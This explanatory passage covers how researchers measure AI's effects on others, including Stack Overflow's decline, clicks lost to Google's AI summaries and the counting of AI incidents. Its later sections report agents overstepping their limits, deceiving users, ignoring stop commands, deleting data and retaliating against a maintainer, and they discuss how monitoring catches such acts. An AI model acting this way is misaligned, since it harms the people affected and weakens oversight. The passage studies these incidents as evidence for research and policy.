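Sometimes the method of counting changes too. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, Wikimedia noticed unusually high traffic around May 2025 and traced it to bots built to pass as people. It improved its bot detection and reclassified the traffic from March to August. After this correction, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, which Wikimedia attributes partly to AI search. Comparing the same months removes seasonal effects. However, if similar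 bots were counted as people in 2024, part of the 8% drop comes from the change in bot detection.

An interrupted time series improves on a simple before-and-after comparison by allowing for an existing trend. For example, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from about 110,000 in early 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or by roughly 7,000 a year. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, they fell to about 40,000. At the old rate, weekly posts would have fallen by about 3,500 in those six months anyway, which leaves about 16,500 of the 20,000 drop to attribute to ChatGPT.

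That calculation is still wrong if something else, such as a slump in hiring programmers, made the decline steeper in the same six months. A comparison with similar sites can help rule this out.

### Stack Overflow against four other sites

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked for sites that resembled Stack Overflow but that ChatGPT was less likely to replace. They chose its Russian-language version and the Chinese site Segmentfault, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. They added two mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The main analysis covers January 2022 to May 2023 and uses this model:

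log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (Stack Overflow after the launch) + error

The site effect accounts for differences in forum size, and the week effect accounts for anything that changed posting on all five sites, such as a shared holiday. β is the additional change at Stack Overflow after the launch. The estimate was −0.163, and e^−0.163 is 0.85, so Stack Overflow had about 15% fewer posts than expected, averaged over the period after the launch. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 24% for this reduction.

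The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and it levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. The three designs give different answers for that point:

| Design | Expected weekly posts without ChatGPT | Actual weekly posts | Loss attributed to ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before-and-after | 60,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 (33%) |
| Interrupted time series | 56,500 | 40,000 | 16,500 (29%) |
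| Difference-in-differences | 53,300 | 40,000 | 13,300 (25%) |

The last row is calculated from the published 25%, since 40,000 is 75% of about 53,300. It implies that Stack Overflow would have lost about 11% of its posts even without ChatGPT, similar to the losses at the other sites.

The key assumption is that Stack Overflow and the other sites would have followed parallel trends without the launch. The team checked this by estimating the weekly gap between them before the launch, which should stay near zero, and by allowing each site its own trend. An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used data from 2019 onwards and separate trends for each site, and estimated an effect of nearly 16%, so the result doesn't depend much on those choices.

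A bigger limitation is that the comparison has only one affected site. If an unrelated problem had hit Stack Overflow alone in the winter of ChatGPT's release, the model's estimate of ChatGPT's effect would include it. Weekly data can't fix this. A site picked at random from a group of five has a one in five chance of being the one with the largest fall.

Posts on Stack Overflow fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had plenty of training data. Across 69 topics, the correlation between a language's popularity and the change in posting was −0.45. A general problem with the site, unrelated to AI, would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is a less likely explanation for the decline.

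### Objections to the Stack Overflow result

Stack Overflow was already shrinking, but the earlier trend does not fully explain its drop. The site shrank as much in six months as it would have in nearly three years at the earlier rate, and the comparison sites had no similar drop.

Moderation is harder to rule out. Stack Overflow effectively banned ChatGPT-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's launch. If moderators deleted some human posts by mistake, or if suspicion discouraged people from posting, some of the decline came from the ban. ChatGPT would still be the ultimate cause, but the remedy would be different. The timing suggests the ban wasn't the main reason, because the steady decline began about eight weeks after the launch and grew for months.

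A third possibility is that the site lost only easy questions that nobody would miss. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in the votes that posts received. They also found that posts by first-time users fell by 8%, compared with about 22% for people who had posted between one and 100 times and 15% for those with more than 100 posts, so the site wasn't just losing beginners. But votes measure how much readers like a post, not how difficult the question is. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study of another knowledge-sharing site where questions became more complex after ChatGPT's launch, as one would expect if people took the simpler ones elsewhere.

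Other research supports the overall decline but not every detail. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) estimated a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks, using a weighted comparison designed to account for seasonal changes. It found no such fall on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for conversation as well as answers. Unlike del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, it found a sharp drop among new users. More recently, *Coding Alone?* found that programmers' output on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had become less closely tied to their public discussion there. This is consistent with programmers turning to AI for private help, but doesn't prove that they did.

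Whether fewer posts are a harm is a separate question. A programmer who gets a quick answer from ChatGPT is better off, but any harm falls on later programmers who would have read the public answer. Its size depends on whether a model can give them an equally good one.

### Bans and outages

In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who has access to AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator abruptly blocked ChatGPT, and the service stayed offline there for about four weeks. The timing was unrelated to what programmers were doing, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere.

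*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used GitHub data to study the effect of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban. In the first two business days after the ban, the chance that a developer at an organisation published a new software release fell by about 50%, then quickly recovered. Total activity showed no systematic change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined the same ban and found no systematic effect on the overall output of more experienced developers, while less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to show some output in the first two business days. The estimated effect therefore depends on which developers and activities a study counts.

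Researchers could use Italy's ChatGPT ban to measure what happened when people suddenly lost a tool they had been using for a few months, but not the effect of using it for years. Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through VPNs, so the measured effect is smaller than the effect of losing access completely.

These studies also measured effects on likely users rather than on outsiders. A study of externalities could check whether Italian-language programming forums received more questions during the ban and fewer once it ended. *Beyond Code* uses both the start and the end of the ban, with France or Portugal for comparison. A change that appears when the ban starts and reverses when it ends is better evidence than a single change, because a coincidental trend is unlikely to reverse on that day.

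An outage works in a similar way but lasts only hours. If visits to a forum rise by 5% whenever a popular chatbot goes down, the chatbot is probably taking some of the forum's visitors. But services may be more likely to fail when demand is high, so the researcher should compare each outage with the same hour in other weeks. Many people will also wait for the chatbot to return, so this comparison can miss visitors who have stopped using forums.

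### Search summaries and lost visits

Google's AI Overviews are the best-studied case of displacement. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

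This comparison isn't causal, because Google doesn't show summaries at random. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches beginning with a question word, but only 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types a shop's name wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may leave without clicking even if there is no summary. Pew also repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March. Google told MediaPost that the method was flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative.

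In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, four Pew researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later adjusted for some of these differences by controlling for each person's habits, the length of the search, and whether it was a question. Summaries were still associated with significantly fewer clicks. The researchers say they can't make causal claims, since searches may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

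Google's staggered launch provided a natural experiment. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles. The US got AI Overviews by default in May 2024, while Germany didn't have them by default during the study. The study's averages are enough to reproduce the main estimate:

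| Monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Later visits as a share of earlier visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 84.3% |
| German | 624 | 557 | 89.2% |

English Wikipedia articles lost 15.7% of their search visits, while German articles, which had no AI summaries, lost 10.8%. English visits therefore fell by about 5.5% relative to German visits (84.3% / 89.2% = 94.5%), and by 4.8% relative to French visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

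About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the summaries affected only US readers, a 5% overall drop in search visits would mean a drop of about 13% among those readers. The actual US drop is probably smaller, because Google extended the summaries to other countries during the study.

The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period showed a fall of 16.5%. The German result remained significant only if any unrelated divergence after the launch was no more than about 40% as large as the biggest one before it. For French, the limit was 35%, and both margins are fairly narrow. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure.

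Some sites may benefit from AI. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Reddit communities received more comments after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit. We therefore can't assume that results for Wikipedia apply to the whole web.

### A randomised test of search summaries

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomised experiment without Google's help. They recruited 1,065 US adults to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for 374 randomly chosen participants and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw the normal page, and the rest used Google's conversational AI Mode.

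| Clicks to outside websites per search | Normal page | Summaries hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Summaries reduced clicks by 38% where they appeared. The second row is a check because it covers pages where the extension had nothing to remove, so the two groups should behave alike. The small difference between them could be due to chance. Across all searches, summaries reduced clicks by about 19%, which is the more relevant figure for total traffic.

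The table also helps interpret Pew's result. With the summaries hidden, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have had one (0.61) as on other searches (0.66). The type of search therefore explains only a little of the gap in this experiment, and the summaries may also have caused most of the gap Pew found, though Pew's data alone couldn't establish that.

Dropout was similar in the two main groups, and over 95% of people in them noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. Many more people dropped out of the AI Mode group, so Agarwal and Sen treat its even lower click rate as exploratory. They also found that summaries reduced clicks only at the top of the page. Google chose where each summary appeared, so this difference could reflect the kind of search rather than the position.

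Google responds that people search more and visit better pages. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year, but gave no figures that outsiders could check. Even if the claim is true, it compares clicks with the previous year's rather than with what they would have been without AI summaries. If clicks per search fell by 19% while the number of searches grew by about 23%, total clicks would stay the same.

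The experiment doesn't settle whether summaries make people search more. People with summaries made about 98 searches over the two weeks, compared with about 93 for people without them. The difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with summaries increasing searches by about a fifth. The evidence on click quality goes against Google's position. In their revised results, Agarwal and Sen found a 39.8% fall in clicks and no difference in how long people stayed on the websites they visited or how quickly they left.

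The two main groups were equally satisfied with Google and rated its information as equally good and equally easy to find. But a five-point satisfaction scale could miss a saving of a few seconds per search, so Radsch goes too far in concluding that the summaries give users nothing. The participants were also paid volunteers using Chrome on a desktop computer, so the effect on phones could be different.

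A single site can run its own test by withdrawing from Google's AI features. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that did this. Such a test estimates what a site loses by leaving while Google continues to summarise everyone else's pages. This helps an owner decide whether to opt out, but it can't measure how many visits the site would get if the summaries didn't exist.

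### When the comparison group changes too

Most of these designs need a comparison group that AI doesn't affect, and such groups are becoming harder to find. Suppose a chatbot reduces posts by 30% at one forum and by 8% at the comparison forum. The first forum keeps 70% of its posts and the second keeps 92%. Since 70/92 is about 76%, the study reports a fall of about 24% instead of 30%.

This is why del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% a lower bound and did not extend the comparison beyond May 2023. Weekly posts had fallen to about 30,000 by May 2024, but by then people in Russia and China could use other models, and models had become much better at mathematics.

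A comparison site can also make the loss look larger than it is. If 100 of a recipe site's 1,000 daily visitors move to a similar site that also had 1,000, the first has 900 and the second 1,100. A researcher who uses the second site as the comparison would estimate a fall of 18%, although the first site lost only 10% of its visitors and the two together lost none. Before choosing a comparison site, researchers should therefore ask where people would go if they left the affected one.

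Experiments on individuals can also miss harm to the web as a whole, because hiding summaries from 374 people doesn't change the web they search. If lower traffic eventually makes publishers write less, people with and without summaries will both find fewer good pages, so comparing the two groups won't measure that loss.

### When several developers contribute

ChatGPT had few rivals at launch, so researchers could treat its release as the arrival of chatbots in general. Isolating one model's effect is much harder when several companies offer similar products. Even a perfect record of which model produced each output wouldn't always show how much of the harm each developer caused.

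Suppose the volunteers who maintain a piece of software can read 100 bug reports a week. Users of developer A's model send 80 AI-written reports, and users of developer B's model send 70, leaving 50 unread. Removing either developer's reports would eliminate the backlog, so each developer seems responsible for all 50 unread reports, which adds up to twice the actual backlog.

Dividing the backlog by volume assigns about 27 reports to A and 23 to B. Another method, the Shapley value, averages what each developer adds over every possible order of arrival. Whichever arrives first adds no backlog and the second adds 50, so each developer's average is 25, and the method assigns them 25 reports each. Both methods give shares that add up to the total, but choosing between them requires a judgement about fairness that can't be replaced by collecting more data.

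Users can also switch models when one is withdrawn. If A withdrew its model and three-quarters of those reports came through B's model instead, the volunteers would still receive 130 reports and leave 30 unread. A's withdrawal would therefore reduce the number of unread reports by 20, while removing both models would reduce it by 50. A regulator needs the first figure to assess a rule for one company and the second to assess a rule for the whole industry.

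### Randomising a launch by region

A developer could avoid many of these problems by choosing at random where to launch a feature first. Companies already run similar tests on individual users. *The Washington Post* ran one in October and November 2024, before it launched AI answers in its site search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses the results for 37,561 readers, of whom 10,922 saw AI answers. The newspaper assigned readers by browser cookie, and the share who got AI answers varied from day to day, so the analysis adjusts for when each reader joined.

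Randomly choosing which users get an AI feature is good for measuring what users do, but less useful for measuring harm to a local newspaper, because the paper has readers in both groups and its total revenue reflects both. If every user in a region gets the feature at once, researchers can compare newspapers in that region with newspapers in regions without it.

For example, a search company could test AI summaries of local news as follows:

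1. Match 40 regions into 20 pairs with similar populations and past traffic to local news sites.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and launch in the winning region six months before the other.
3. Have the newspapers or an independent auditor record total visits, subscriptions and the number of original local stories.
4. Publish the main outcome and the analysis plan before the launch.
5. Compare the change within each pair, counting regions instead of users.

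The number of region pairs limits how precise the result can be. If the difference within a pair typically varies by six percentage points for unrelated reasons, 20 pairs give a standard error of 6/√20, or about 1.3 points, so the study could reliably detect an effect of about four points. Adding millions of users in the same 40 regions would hardly help. Local sites are the best choice because a national newspaper would lose money from the launch regions and might cut its reporting everywhere, including in the comparison regions.

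The company could also give the feature to a quarter of users in some regions and three-quarters in others. If people without the feature find fewer original stories in the regions where more users have it, the feature is affecting people who don't use it.

Consent is the main ethical difficulty. Agarwal and Sen's participants agreed to take part, and a university ethics board approved the study. A local newspaper in a launch region has no such choice, and six months of lost visits could lead it to lay someone off. The case for randomising is strongest when the company will launch everywhere anyway and nobody knows whether the feature is harmful, because then the experiment changes only who gets it first. Even so, an independent board should be able to stop the trial if losses pass a limit set in advance, and the company should compensate sites for their losses. A company shouldn't use a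 random launch to study a feature that lets people undress strangers in photos, because the harm is already clear and a more precise measurement wouldn't justify causing more of it.

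## Collecting incidents and deciding when to raise an alarm

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, gave this incident the highest score for strength of evidence among the 698 they found on X. A random sample of web pages would almost certainly have missed it.

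Researchers study harms this rare or new by collecting incidents, which are documented events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. One good incident report is enough to show that something can happen, but working out how often it happens is much harder because most incidents are missing from these collections.

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone and numbers each incident. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828. Most entries come from news reports, although some recent ones use notices from a New York hospital and a Japanese city.

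The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the collection of AI incidents from the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. Language models discard the irrelevant ones and label the rest as incidents, where harm has occurred, or hazards, where harm could plausibly occur. The models then check the label against the individual articles and merge similar events.

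In September 2026 OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. These counts are a poor measure of harm, because one event can produce several entries and one entry can cover many cases. On 12 September the monitor logged two separate hazards for what looks like the same news, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow AI development. It also adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a new event. But OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* records the nearly 700 cases in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study as one incident.

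Both databases reflect what journalists choose to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event to report. Coverage also changes over time, because more interest in AI brings more reports but familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that under-reporting is probably the much larger problem.

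Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that affect a raw count of incidents: how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 2024 entries described two people, while those for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few summarised many cases, including one that drew on an OpenAI statement about its users.

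Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating total harm and total use separately for each period, then comparing their growth rates. If harm doubles while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. They recommend giving no answer when experts can't agree on an estimate or when the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more detailed. It describes 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions and grades each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent's deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

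None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case in the catalogue. An agent that did hide the evidence would be unlikely to appear there, though, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The catalogue is also a poor guide to which company's agents behave worst. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from over 100 successful attempts at cheating. Three come from an OpenAI blog post, two from companies that asked not to be named, and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, so a developer that published nothing would have fewer cases listed than Anthropic.

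Detailed cases are most useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level facts, and that outsiders can't determine causes when developers don't release the full reports. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators needed access to the logs to reconstruct what had happened.

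### Screenshots posted on X

Users often notice an agent's misbehaviour long before a database records it. On 23 February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw, a free tool for running AI agents, tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored commands to stop. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 112 posts about the incident within 17 days. The AI Incident Database added it between May and July.

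The team looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its user or developer didn't intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction or concealing something, so not all of the 698 incidents are cases of scheming.

They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in four stages:

| Stage | What the team did | Remaining |
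| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | Had a cheap language model remove posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Had Claude Opus 4.6 read the text and images and score the evidence from 0 to 9, then kept scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
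| Incident analysis | Removed experiments and merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The 183,420 posts are those that passed a deliberately loose filter, although the study describes them as transcripts. Only about one in 205 scored 5 or more.

A score of 5 means that the evidence is clear and scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but either the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. With a threshold of 6, the total would have been 182.

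Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and much of it fell on users, who lost files or databases. A few incidents affected other people. Besides the matplotlib case, one agent published malicious packages to a public software registry, and an internal coding tool at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that agents misunderstanding their instructions could explain many of the more serious losses. This distinction matters much less for measuring externalities than for studying scheming, because losing a database harms its owner equally either way.

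### Explaining a 4.9-fold rise

The team found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed pre-screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. The increase is far too large to be chance. But the number of incidents found is the product of four things:

incidents found = agent tasks × misbehaviour per task × share of cases that users post × share of posted cases that the method detects

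Growth in use could account for much of the rise, since OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during those five months. Suppose, for illustration, that people gave agents 2.5 times as many tasks and became 1.5 times as likely to post about a failure. Reports would then rise 3.75-fold even if agents misbehaved no more often per task, and the rest of the observed rise would imply about 30% more misbehaviour per task. If the number of tasks had instead grown 3.3-fold, with the same change in posting, these two factors would explain the whole rise.

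The 1.7-fold rise in discussion doesn't settle this, because the discussion includes jokes, vague worries and commentary from people who may never have used an agent. A better comparison would be the number of tasks agents carried out, which developers know. Without that number, a researcher could count posts in which people show an agent completing a job.

Posting habits may have changed too. A post without a transcript was supposed to score zero, so the count would rise if users became more likely to attach a screenshot. The email deletion and the matplotlib dispute both went viral in the final month. Merging the 112 posts about the email deletion stops that event from inflating the total, but it doesn't correct for people who read the story and then posted about their own incidents.

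Classifier error is a less likely explanation, at least if the error rate stayed constant. Suppose the model wrongly accepted one in every 1,000 pre-screened posts, and each became a separate incident. That would be 31 false incidents in the first month and 53 in the last. Removing them leaves 34 and 266, a 7.8-fold increase, so a constant error rate would have made the growth look smaller than it was. Classifier error could have produced the growth only if the error rate rose, perhaps because newer agents write more dramatic confessions when users confront them.

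The team's check of the classifier can't rule this out. Two people scored 52 posts, and the model's agreement with their combined score (0.77, where 1 is perfect) was slightly better than their agreement with each other (0.70). But the team chose the posts to cover a range of behaviours, so the sample can't be used to estimate the error rate across all 183,420 posts. Checking a few hundred random posts from each month would show whether the error rate had changed.

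The team also missed some duplicates when merging posts. They counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five separate incidents, although their notes describe one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list and another as a follow-up to a codebase wipe. Such mistakes are probably too few to affect the trend.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They searched only X, whose users lean towards technology workers, and many professionals can't share what happens at work, so the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. The study is good evidence that these behaviours happen outside laboratories and that reports of them increased sharply, but it can't show that agents became more likely to misbehave.

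### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Capture–recapture can estimate how many incidents two lists both missed, just as it can estimate how many exposed computers two scans both missed. The estimated total number of incidents is the product of the two lists' sizes divided by the number of incidents on both lists. This estimate is reliable only if the lists are independent.

In this invented example, the true total is 400 incidents. In the first column, one list comes from news reports and the other from a complaints line whose callers have no connection with the press. In the second column, both lists come from the news, which covered only 100 of the incidents, and each list includes 80 of those 100.

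| | News and complaints | Two news lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents on list A | 120 | 80 |
| Incidents on list B | 80 | 80 |
| Incidents on both | 24 | 64 |
| Different incidents found | 176 | 96 |
| Estimated total | 120 × 80 / 24 = 400 | 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 |

If the lists are independent, the method recovers the true total, although an overlap of only 24 incidents gives a wide 95% range of about 280 to 500. If both lists come from the news, the method correctly estimates how many incidents the news covered but misses the other 300. The large overlap would also mislead the researcher into thinking the lists were nearly complete.

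The main public databases are much closer to the second column. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. All 9,705 were based on publicly available news articles, so adding a third news database doesn't capture incidents that the news didn't cover.

Errors can also push the estimate up. If the researcher fails to match 16 of the 64 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. The estimate also rises when the lists favour different kinds of incident. X users post about coding agents, while newspapers tend to cover deaths and lawsuits, so lists drawn from the two sources will share few incidents even if each is nearly complete for its own kind. Estimating each type of harm separately reduces this problem.

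### Spotting an unusual complaint about one product

Drug regulators face a similar difficulty, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. One tool they use is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a given side effect with the same share for all other drugs.

Suppose a complaints service for website owners and software maintainers has received these reports (all invented):

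| | Agent deleted someone else's data | Other complaints | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A's agent | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other agents | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

Deletions make up 10% of complaints about A's agent and 2% of complaints about other agents, a ratio of 5. The 95% interval is about 3.4 to 7.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If A's agent simply had more users than the others, all its complaints should rise together and the ratio would stay near 1. The ratio is therefore more useful than a raw count when nobody outside the company knows how many people use the product.

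A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure risk. If A's agent has an outage that brings in 600 unrelated complaints, deletions fall to 4% of its complaints and the ratio drops from 5 to 2, although the agent is deleting as much as before. A news story about deletions would raise the ratio by prompting more complaints about them. If every company's agent has the same fault, the ratio will be about 1 for all of them.

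Complaints about AI from outsiders will often lack a product name. Drug regulators rarely have this problem because patients usually know which medicine they took, but a maintainer whose files disappear may not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose agent it was. If some companies' agents identify themselves and others don't, the honest companies will be named in more complaints.

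### Watching a forum every day

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The public didn't start debating the model's effects on users until April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users excessively.

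To find out whether anyone could have noticed sooner, the team built a monitor called PuLSE and ran it through the old posts in date order. PuLSE sorts posts into 64 topics and uses a statistical test each day to check whether a chosen topic has grown by more than 5% over its earlier level. A separate test checks whether the topics still describe the posts well, and PuLSE learns new ones when they don't, which happened three times in the period. The earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, more than five months before the public debate.

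PuLSE benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the team already knew that therapy mattered when they chose it. An alert for posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have come at about the same time, and an analyst in 2024 might have investigated that instead or dismissed both. When PuLSE used the topics it had learned by March 2023, it never raised an alert about therapy, because its early version of that topic was too crude.

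A topic's share of posts also differs from its share of use. In the week after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints Dai and colleagues identified involved emotional attachment or support, while other researchers estimated that such uses made up under 2% of ChatGPT messages. People post about what surprises or upsets them. Reddit's users also tend to be younger, more male and more educated than average.

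Emotional dependence mainly harms users, so it isn't an externality. But the same monitor could follow forums where website owners complain about crawlers or volunteers complain about AI-written bug reports.

### Setting the alarm

Practitioners repeatedly told Rao and colleagues that they wanted guidance on incident monitoring. An alarm needs at least a baseline, a threshold, a person who responds and an action for that person to take.

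The AI Incident Database shows how a baseline can mislead. The *AI Incident Roundup* covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025, 108 for the next quarter and 109 for the one after that. If incidents arrived at random around the average of 106, a quarter would rarely have more than about 127. The edition for May to July 2026 reports 148 (Atherton, 2026).

An automatic alarm would have gone off. But at least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed some election videos there and then searched back through local news. Without those 15, the count is 133, which is still above the alarm threshold, but the batch also included collections of older reports about self-driving cars and chatbots. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The steady numbers before May may partly reflect how many cases the staff had time to process.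 Anyone using a database for an alarm should therefore search the same sources in the same way each week and count incidents by the date they happened.

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on fresh data every week for a year, has a 93% chance of going off at least once even if nothing has changed. Watching 20 topics this way would produce about 52 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

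PuLSE avoids this with tests that stay valid however often someone looks. One such test works like a bet. Suppose 10% of complaints normally concern deleted data, and an analyst wants to know whether the share has risen to 20%. The analyst starts with a stake of £1, multiplies it by 2 for each complaint about deletion and by 8/9 for every other complaint, and raises an alarm if it reaches £10. If the share is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet makes no money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches £10 is at most one in ten. If the share has risen to 20%, the stake typically reaches £10 after about 50 complaints. Dai and colleagues use the same 10% limit on false alarms.

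The right threshold also depends on what happens next. An action is worth taking when the probability that the harm is real exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If an investigation costs £1,000 and would prevent £50,000 of damage, it is worthwhile at a probability of 2%. Suspending a product at a cost of £30,000 to prevent the same damage requires 60%. A sensible alarm therefore has more than one level:

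| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Signal | Share of complaints about company A's agent that involve deleting an outsider's data |
| Baseline | 10%, from the previous six months |
| First threshold | The stake reaches £10 |
| Responder | A named analyst, with a deputy for weekends and holidays |
| First action | Within a day, read the complaints, remove duplicates and ask the company to check its logs |
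| Second threshold | Evidence confirms two separate cases with the same cause |
| Second action | Warn likely victims and ask the company to restrict the feature |
| Exception | A single death or serious break-in goes straight to the second action |
| Restart | Begin a new test after each major model release |

Harms that spread quickly need more frequent checks. A monthly count would have been too slow for Grok's image feature, which X took more than a week to limit after requests surged. For dependence on a chatbot, a month's delay matters less than having a baseline from before the problem began.

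### What companies have to report

Three laws require some developers to report incidents to authorities. The deadline under the EU's AI Act is between two and 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the deadline is 15 days under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

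| Law | Who must report | Deadline | What they must report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days | Serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
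| New York RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | 72 hours | Much the same as California |

New York's is the shortest of the standard deadlines, but a deadline helps only once the company knows about the incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also argue that an emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes.

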